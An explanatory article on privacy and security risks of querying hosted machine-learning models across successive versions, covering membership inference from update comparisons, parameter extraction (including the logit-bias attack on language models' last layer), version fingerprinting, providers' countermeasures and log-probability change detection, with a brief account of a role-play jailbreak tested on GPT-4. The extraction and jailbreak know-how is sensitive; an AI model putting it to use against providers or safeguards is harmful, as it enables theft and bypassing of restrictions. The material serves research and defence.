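# Security risks of querying a hosted machine-learning model across its successive versions

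## How hosted models are queried and revised

A hosted machine-learning model is one that a company runs on its own computers and offers as a service over the internet. Through an interface called a prediction API (application programming interface), customers send the model inputs, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, and receive a prediction or text. Customers do not see the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer.

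Providers of hosted models add newer data, remove a person's records on request, shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, or tighten its filters. Each such change is a revision, and a version is the model between two revisions. Anyone who keeps one version's answers can compare them with the next version's, and the differences carry information about what the provider changed. An outsider may learn only that a change took place, but at worst the comparison exposes some of the data behind the change.

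### What a request returns

The simplest hosted models are classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. OpenAI runs one that detects harmful content. A customer submits a text or an image, and OpenAI returns an overall flag. For each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and graphic violence, it also returns a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A label reveals much less about a model than a score does. If a classifier with ten classes returns only the most likely label, each answer carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and the label for a given input stays the same until a revision moves the boundary between two classes past that input. If the service returns a probability for every class, the same request yields nine independent numbers (the tenth follows because they sum to one), and almost any change in the model's parameters alters them.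 A photograph that the old version rated 0.91 "cat" and the new version rates 0.88 "cat" keeps its label, but a customer who sees the probabilities can tell that the model has changed.

Language models need a little more explanation. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, write in this form:

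p(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for a long passage, so engineers prefer its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means even odds and −9.21 means one chance in ten thousand. If three tokens have log probabilities of −0.2, −1.1 and −0.7, the passage has a log probability of −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.135.

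OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a single request to a language model. The customer sends a list of messages, the name of a model and some optional settings. One setting, the temperature, controls how random the choice of tokens is. Another adds a number between −100 and 100 to the model's raw score for a chosen token, which at the extremes bans the token or forces it. The API returns the text, the name of the model, a count of the tokens used and the reason the text stopped, such as a natural end, a length limit or the removal of content by a filter. If the model supports it, the customer can also request the log probability of each token in the answer and of up to twenty of the most likely candidates at each position. If a token in the answer is outside the top twenty, the API returns −9999 in place of its log probability. The limit was originally lower, and OpenAI's *Using logprobs*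 (2023) gives it as five.

An API that returns log probabilities for only twenty candidate tokens, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, still gives precise figures. If a service returns only text, each answer is a random draw, so an outsider has to repeat the query and count the results to estimate a probability. The error of that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. Measuring the probability of an even-odds token with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 requests, while an API with log probabilities needs one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. Text alone is still useful for imitating a model, since a long answer shows what the model knows and how it works through a task.

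Many recent models also write a reasoning record before answering. Customers usually cannot read it. OpenAI's API reference page *Shared* describes an option to receive a summary instead, and the token count in a response still shows how long the reasoning was.

### Kinds of revision

A provider who retrains from scratch discards the old parameters, starts from random values and trains on the whole dataset, including the new records. Two models retrained this way on identical data would still differ slightly because of their different starting values, and anyone comparing versions has to account for that noise. In continued training, the provider keeps the current parameters and trains them further on only the new records. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Updates-Leak* that training from scratch is often too expensive, which makes continued training common. The data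 that a revision adds or removes is called its update set. One would expect continued training to leave a clearer trace of that set, since the model is trained further on only the new records.

Providers may also revise a model to remove data rather than add it. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a provider may then have to remove a record's influence from a model as well as delete the record from a database. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes two methods. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, either from the beginning or from a saved intermediate point, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to cancel the record's influence. Exact unlearning gives stronger privacy but requires more computation.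 With either method, the older version was trained on the record, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues observe that a provider may be unable to recall every copy of that version, because some users are slow to install the replacement and others may have copied the old model.

Compression lowers the cost of running a model without using new data. The provider stores each parameter with fewer digits, or drops parameters that contribute little, which slightly changes the model's answers.

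Some revisions leave the model's parameters unchanged. A provider can rewrite the standing instructions placed before every customer's message, or replace the filter that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic among the parts that can change around a fixed Claude model, and says that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. To a customer who missed the notice, such a fix would look much like retraining, and the customer could tell the versions apart only by testing them.

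### Endpoints and snapshots

The name in a request determines whether a customer can count on getting the same model later. An endpoint is one named address of a prediction API, and the provider may change the model behind it. A snapshot is a version that the provider keeps available under a fixed name, which usually includes a date. For the harmful-content classifier, OpenAI's *Moderations* lists an endpoint, omni-moderation-latest, and a snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26.

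OpenAI says it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns customers that rules built on the scores may need recalibrating. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier replacement, said that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely content was to match a category. A customer's unchanged rule to block everything scoring above 0.7 could therefore block different messages after the switch.

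Providers differ in how much warning they give before changing the model behind a name. OpenAI's chat-latest name follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company's changelog lists four updates to it between late June and late November 2026. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email. The models behind its "stable" names usually do not change. Anthropic used to offer short aliases for its dated snapshots. According to its *Models overview* in 2025, it typically moved these aliases to the newest snapshot within a week of release. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left dates out of its snapshot names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot that looks like a moving alias.

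This also confuses customers. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks when the name gpt-4o began to point to the August 6, 2024 snapshot. The thread includes a user-made list of which snapshot each name points to, but not when it began to do so.

### Three ways to hold two versions

The method with the fewest requirements is to record answers before and after a change. An outsider picks a fixed set of inputs, stores the model's answers, waits for a revision and sends the same inputs again. Salem and colleagues call these inputs the probing set. They take the class probabilities from both rounds and subtract one list from the other, so that 100 inputs to a ten-class model give 1,000 differences to study. This works even on an endpoint whose provider keeps no old versions. The drawback is that the outsider has to start before the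 revision, and cannot think of a better question afterwards, because the old version is gone. (Google's two weeks' notice, meant for customers with software to test, is equally convenient for someone making such a recording.)

That drawback disappears when a provider serves two snapshots at the same time. The outsider can send both the same query, compare the answers, and use the difference to choose the next query. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assume this kind of simultaneous access, which is easy to get. In October 2026 OpenAI's model list included the GPT-4o snapshots of August and November 2024, neither with a shutdown date. Deprecated models also remain available for a while. OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced on June 2, 2026 that several older image models would shut down on December 1, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes deprecated models as still functional. In September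 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, so only those customers could still compare them with other versions. However, commercial snapshots released months apart probably differ in much more than one batch of data, which makes their differences harder to interpret.

The remaining route doesn't require the provider to supply a second version. Many organisations take a publicly available language model and train it further on their own documents. In an example from Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, a company builds an email autocompletion tool by training a public model such as GPT-2 on its past correspondence. An employee with access to the tool can download GPT-2, including its parameters, and compare the two, treating GPT-2 as the earlier version. The differences between the models come from the company's email, which the employee may have no right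 to read despite being allowed to use the tool.

### What is at stake

Four things are at risk: the training data, the model itself, its resistance to attack and the content of the next version.

Much training data comes from people who never meant to publish it. The basic attack on it is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, showing that a man's file was in the training data reveals his diagnosis. The simplest method NIST describes works because training reduces a model's error on the records it trains on. The attacker measures the error on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. In a more refined method, attackers train shadow models, which imitate the target, on data they choose themselves.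 They can then practise on models whose training records they know. Attackers can also compare two versions of the target, since a record on which the error drops sharply after a revision may well belong to the update set. More ambitious attackers try to reconstruct the records themselves.

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a close imitation of it, from its outputs. A rival lender could send many thousands of invented applicants to a hosted credit-scoring model and train its own model on the returned scores. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the usual way to imitate a language model. Developers also use it routinely for legitimate purposes. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, released on July 6, 2026, is a cheaper distilled model for voice applications. Distillation becomes an attack when an outsider applies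 it to someone else's model without permission.

**Resistance to attack.** An attacker can evade a classifier by altering an input slightly, so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still recognise it. With a language model, the attacker looks for wording that gets round the restrictions on its output. NIST notes that model extraction is often a step towards such attacks, since an attacker can search a copy for weaknesses at leisure and then try them on the original. An attacker who already has a working method will want to know whether it still works after the next revision. Comparing answers from before and after a filter change may also show which requests the provider has begun to worry about.

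Some providers train the next version of a model on what customers submit or on how they rate the answers, so customers can influence its training data. Poisoning is when an attacker deliberately exploits this influence by planting examples that will teach the next version something false or useful to the attacker.

Against the first of these dangers there is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a training process releases. In its original form the definition considers two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and requires of the training process M that, for every set S of possible results,

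P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. If a hospital trains with ε = 0.1, adding one patient's file can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so the finished model is very weak evidence that the file was included. The usual training method achieves this by capping each record's influence and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy, and practitioners often settle for much larger values of ε. NIST cites the 2020 US census release, with ε = 19.61. By the formula above, that value allows one record to make a result more than 300 million times as likely, so any protection in practice depends on attacks falling far short of the worst case.

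Differential privacy's guarantee weakens over successive versions. If a provider trains two versions on the same record, the two values of ε add up. The guarantee also weakens as it covers more records. For an update set of 100 records at ε = 0.1 each, the combined value is 10, and the permitted factor is about 22,000. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that a guarantee strong enough to hide the whole update set would also keep the new version from being much better than the old one, although the provider made the revision to learn from that data. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, since it protects the data and not the model.

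## Recovering model parameters from the probabilities an API returns

Model extraction is easiest when the model is small and the API returns precise probabilities. In 2016 both conditions were common. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload a dataset, trained a model on it and answered queries about new cases. Google and BigML also let model owners charge other users for each prediction. Each label came with a confidence value, which BigML gave to five decimal places and Amazon to sixteen significant digits. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these values were enough to reconstruct many models exactly.

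### Solving for a small model

All of these services offered logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

An outsider can reverse the last step, because the log-odds of the returned probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias b. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them, provided that the equations are linearly independent.

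For example, a lender's logistic regression model might have two features, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. A customer who sends the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) gets back probabilities of about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Their log-odds are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

Now suppose the lender revises the model, and the same three queries return 0.646, 0.917 and 0.401. The log-odds are now about 0.6, 2.4 and −0.4, so the bias has risen by 0.1, the first weight has fallen to 1.8 and the second has stayed where it was. All three applicants would get the same decision as before, yet the customer knows exactly what changed. (Three decimal places leave an error of up to about 0.01 in each parameter, so a much smaller revision would disappear in the rounding.)

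Knowing the change this precisely can even reveal the data behind it. If the lender had revised the model with a single training step on one new record, the usual update rule would have changed each weight by the bias change times the record's value for that feature. Dividing the weight changes, −0.2 and 0, by the bias change, 0.1, would then give the record's feature values, (−2, 0). Real revisions involve many records and steps, so this division would not recover the individual records.

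Tramèr and colleagues extracted every logistic regression they tried, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, each model cost less than ten cents to extract. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training a model on more records does not make it more expensive to copy. They attacked only models in their own accounts, and reported the attacks to the companies hosting them in February 2016.

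With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, but standard optimisation software still solves them. Copying a 650-parameter model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units were harder to copy, taking 5,410 queries on average before the copy matched more than 99.9 per cent of predictions.

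By default, Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before applying the model and did not publish the bin edges. The attackers found the edges by gradually changing one feature's value until the output jumped. Because Amazon had set the edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training records, finding them also revealed roughly how the training data were distributed.

Decision trees have no such equations to solve. A tree sorts each input through a series of questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, which has its own label and confidence value. A confidence value with five decimals is often unique to one leaf, so it identifies which leaf the input reached. Tramèr and colleagues mapped a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves on BigML in 1,150 queries by varying one feature at a time and watching for a new value. An attacker with such a map could check for a revision by resending one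 input per leaf. A leaf's confidence reflects how many training records it classified correctly, so if only one leaf's value changed, the provider has probably added or removed records that fall in that leaf.

Copying a model also lets attackers carry out other attacks with fewer queries. An earlier method of reconstructing faces from a face-recognition model would have needed around 800,000 queries for all 40 people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from their own copy.

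### Rounding and withholding the probabilities

The obvious defence is to return less precise probabilities. Rounding them to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect the multiclass models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but the attack still did much better than one using only labels. Rounding worked better for most of the classification trees, because it gave more leaves the same value, which made them impossible to tell apart.

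Extraction takes many more queries when an API returns only labels, but it is still possible. An older method searches for inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes and calculates the weights from them. It took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, fifty times as many as solving equations, though 827 were enough for 99 per cent agreement. For neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave about 99 per cent agreement on realistic inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying at this rate would be cheaper than paying for predictions. However, an attacker who has located the boundary also has a set of inputs whose labels will be the first to change when a revision moves it.

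Differential privacy does not prevent parameter extraction. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this with a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private even though anyone can extract the weights. They suggested that a provider might instead add noise to hide small differences between parameters, and that averaging the predictions of many models might make extraction harder, but they tested neither idea.

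### The last layer of a language model

In March 2024, two teams independently published nearly the same attack on the final step of a large language model's calculation. These models had seemed safe from parameter recovery because they have billions of parameters and their inputs are whole tokens, which an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts to see how the output responds.

By its final step, a language model has reduced the prompt to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, the vector has 4,096 numbers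 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose a toy model has a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each logit is a fixed mixture of the two numbers, such as 3a − b for one token and a + 2b for another. The five logits can therefore vary in only two independent ways, so every output lies on a plane in five-dimensional space. Given the outputs for two different prompts, an outsider can normally write the output for any third prompt as a weighted sum of them. Likewise, if a model has a hidden size of 4,096, each new output after the first 4,096 is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so an outsider can find the hidden size by counting the prompts needed to reach that point.

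Because of rounding errors, no real output is an exact sum of earlier ones. So the attacker computes the singular values of the collected outputs, which measure how far the outputs extend in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models. For five of them, the estimated number of dimensions was within one of the true number. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the paper found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

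The same calculation recovers W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker learns the layer in an unknown coordinate system.

Commercial APIs did not return logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to any token's logit, and the returned figures included the bias. An attacker could push an unlikely token i into the top five with a bias B and compare its log probability, y_i, with that of the normal favourite, y_R:

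z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

If adding a bias of 20 to a token's logit puts it 8 above the token that is most likely without the bias, its true logit is 12 below, which makes it about 163,000 times less likely. Each request could measure four tokens against that top token, so measuring the complete output over 100,000 tokens took 25,000 requests. Finding only the hidden size, h, took fewer requests because an attacker needs the logits of just over h tokens.

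OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models. They found ada's hidden size (1,024) for about $1 and babbage's (2,048) for $2. Recovering the entire last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the hidden sizes of two GPT-3.5 Turbo models cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these sizes and asked the team not to publish them. The team did not extract the last layers of those two models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

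*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden size of 4,096. The team collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a January 2024 snapshot of the model and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They settled on a lower figure because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. This seems reasonable, but it relies partly on a guess about engineering habits.

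### Recognising a version by its outputs

Finlayson and colleagues call the space of a model's possible outputs its image, and propose using it as a signature. To test whether a new output came from a known version, an outsider finds the weighted sum of stored outputs from that version that comes closest to the new one. If the new output came from the same version, the sum matches it almost exactly. The team tested this on successive training checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's image, but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. This precision is plausible because two unrelated 4,096-dimensional spaces inside a 100,000-dimensional one will normally share only a single point.

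Mapping a model's image, the set of outputs it can produce, for the first time takes the most requests. Once the image is known, 4,096 logits are enough to determine the rest of an output from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting them would take about 800 requests. Any further logit can be used to check whether the image still applies.

Comparing both the logits and the image before and after a revision also suggests what the provider did:

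| Logits for the same prompt | Image | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None |
| Different | Same | New hidden instructions, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Differs by a low-rank change | LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small correction to the weights |
| Different | Different | Further training of the whole model |

The second row is probably the most useful to an outsider, since it distinguishes a rewritten system prompt from full retraining, which the text of the answers may not do. The LoRA row is still theoretical, because Finlayson and colleagues left the algorithm for detecting such a change to future work. They tested the signature on open checkpoints, where they knew the right answer, not on an actual revision of a commercial model.

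An attacker learns less from a revision to a language model than from the revision to the lender's model. The attacker recovers each version's last layer in a different, unknown coordinate system, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in each parameter. The attacker can only compare the spaces that the two layers span.

### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period and that OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted the use of log probabilities and bias together. Anthropic had never offered a bias setting, so the attack did not work on its models.

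OpenAI's customers noticed the change immediately. In the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that customers could now request twenty log probabilities instead of five. OpenAI had given ordinary users more information while preventing attackers from using the bias to obtain the log probability of any token they chose.

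An attacker can still recover logits using only the bias setting, but this takes more requests. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this attack by Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 requests per logit, against 0.25 with log probabilities. Removing the bias setting would block both methods, but developers use it to ban words and constrain formats. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding noise to the logits, or extra random dimensions that make the model look wider than it is. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits in a structured way borrowed from methods for marking machine-written text.

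By late 2026 providers had added further restrictions, at least for their newest models. OpenAI still offers the bias setting on supported models, but its *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Customers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Support for the preceding generation was inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from March 2026, a customer who tested several models with reasoning off got log probabilities from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but got a server error when requesting two or more candidates per position.

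Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that it had stopped working on two preview models already in service. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

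Finlayson and colleagues had argued against such restrictions, saying that knowing the hidden size does little for a competitor, while the image lets customers check which model they are paying for. The providers evidently weighed this differently or had other reasons, such as the cost of supporting the feature. If a provider no longer returns log probabilities, a customer who suspects an unannounced revision has to rely on statistical tests of the answers.

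### What twenty log probabilities still reveal

Twenty log probabilities are still useful even when no bias is applied. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that when an API returns true probabilities, an outsider's uncertainty about the full distribution is limited to the total probability of the tokens left out. If the top twenty add up to 0.98, the only unknown is how the remaining 0.02 is divided among the other tokens.

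The returned log-probabilities also reveal the numerical precision of the model's logits. For a given prompt, each log-probability is the token's logit shifted by the same constant. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a shift that turns twenty returned values into numbers that a given format can represent exactly. A single request was enough to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. If a provider made the same switch between two versions of one model, anyone who had saved one such response from each version could detect it. However, the logits' format need not match that of the stored parameters.

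Log probabilities can also expose hidden instructions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reconstructs prompts from the log probabilities a model gives over several steps of its answer, but has less success with the system prompts that providers and developers write. The attack needs log probabilities for more tokens than the API normally returns. Attackers use the bias setting to get them, so removing that setting would stop the attack.

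### One layer out of many

No one has extended these methods to an entire large language model. The attack works on the last layer because that layer only multiplies and adds. The layers before it contain non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past even one of them. The last layer holds only about 131 million parameters, or 2 per cent of the total, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and about 0.4 per cent in the 65-billion-parameter version.

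The attack recovers even that layer only up to an unknown choice of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues note that providers often store each parameter in only four or eight bits, and that very few choices of coordinates would give a matrix of such low-precision numbers. Searching for the right choice is intractable in general, though it might be feasible in particular cases. They see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and leave open whether attacks of this kind are a greater threat than distillation, which needs no log probabilities.

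## Detecting from outside that a hosted model has changed

Anyone who wants to compare a model's answers from before and after a revision has to know when the revision happened. Providers announce only some revisions. Without an announcement, an outsider has to infer the change from the answers, which vary a little even when the model stays the same.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness. Their eight tasks ranged from mathematics to medical exam questions, and some of the results moved a long way:

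| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told primes from composites correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Wrote code that passed as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answered questions it should refuse | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered them when given a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's restrictions, told the model to play an amoral chatbot with no filter. It worked much less often on GPT-4's June snapshot than on the March one, but almost as often on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's working code rate dropped in June because the model put formatting marks around its programs, which the testing site rejected. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, against 52 per cent in March.

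In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not imply a loss of capability, since the later stages of training can suppress an ability without removing it. The first draft of the study by Chen and colleagues had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites, the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the March snapshot still scored 84 per cent, probably because they drew the composites at random. Most composites drawn that way have a small factor, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30.

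Someone who only wants to know whether a model has changed can ignore this dispute, because a new habit is as much a sign of a revision as a lost skill is. Randomness is a bigger problem, since an unchanged model can also answer the same question differently. In an opinion survey, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. But two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8 per cent of the answers, and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0 per cent. Those two figures are needed to estimate how much of the 27 per cent came from the revision.

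Chen and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing they were testing different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under a single API name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

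Benchmarks are too expensive to repeat every hour on many endpoints. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) presents a far cheaper method, which is to send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities returned with it.

One token is enough to detect a change because most revisions affect the whole model. Further training usually changes all the parameters, and so does storing them with fewer digits. The model uses those parameters to answer every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the revision's purpose. The most likely token will probably stay the same after a small revision, but its log probability will shift slightly.

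Log probabilities also vary when the model hasn't changed. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. A provider's computers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. An outsider therefore can't conclude that a model has changed just because the log probabilities in two responses differ in the last few digits.

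The solution is to compare averages. The outsider collects N responses at one time and N at another, and calculates each token's average log probability in both sets. If a token is missing from a response because the API returned only the most likely ones, the lowest log probability in that response takes its place. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

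For example, suppose there are only two tokens. Their averages are −0.50 and −1.20 in the first set, and −0.56 and −1.10 in the second. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so S is 0.08. To find out whether 0.08 is large, the outsider pools the 2N responses, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If only 2 splits in 1,000 give 0.08 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. This procedure is called a permutation test, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the fluctuations.

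Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 variants of each by training it further, deleting some of its parameters or adding noise. They compared the method with a set of algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

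| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, because their confidence intervals overlap considerably. But it is cheaper, and it did better on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one parameter in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half.

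It also detected a single step of ordinary training on a single conversation. So an outsider could in principle notice that a provider had trained a model on one new example, at least if the model were as small as these. All three methods detected LoRA training poorly. In one of the models, a LoRA step moved the parameters about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

### Four months of hourly queries

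Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They could not know when a provider had changed something, so they used a strict test. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Fireworks, a hosting company, had nine on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19, although a revision too small to reach the detection threshold would not have counted. Two of the 37 also appeared on the paid counterparts of free endpoints, so there may have been fewer than 37 separate changes.

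Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One would expect most of the changes to be in these models, since about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host them. Although the published files don't change, a host can change how it runs a model, or store the parameters with fewer digits, under the same model name.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the changes they had found. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the study does not establish why the answers shifted.

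The method needs an API that returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make the test less convenient. On September 24, 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to fail unless they allowed at least 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one. At the study's prices, generating 16 tokens an hour would still cost less than $2 a year.

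### Detecting a change from text alone

Some of the same researchers later developed B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). They look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens.

These prompts are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences between logits. The service divides each token's logit by the temperature before turning the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens have a significant chance of being chosen and their logits differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T) to 1. Suppose the two are exactly tied, and a revision raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability goes from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and an outsider would need about 160,000 requests to see the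 difference at two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50 to 99.995 per cent, so the model almost always gives the same answer and a handful of requests will show the change.

Most prompts have one output that is clearly the most likely. For these prompts, a low temperature makes a change harder to detect, because the model returns that output every time, before and after the revision. Chauvin and colleagues analysed small changes to a model's parameters and proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for these prompts. For prompts whose most likely outputs are tied, they proved that it grows without limit, apart from rare exceptions.

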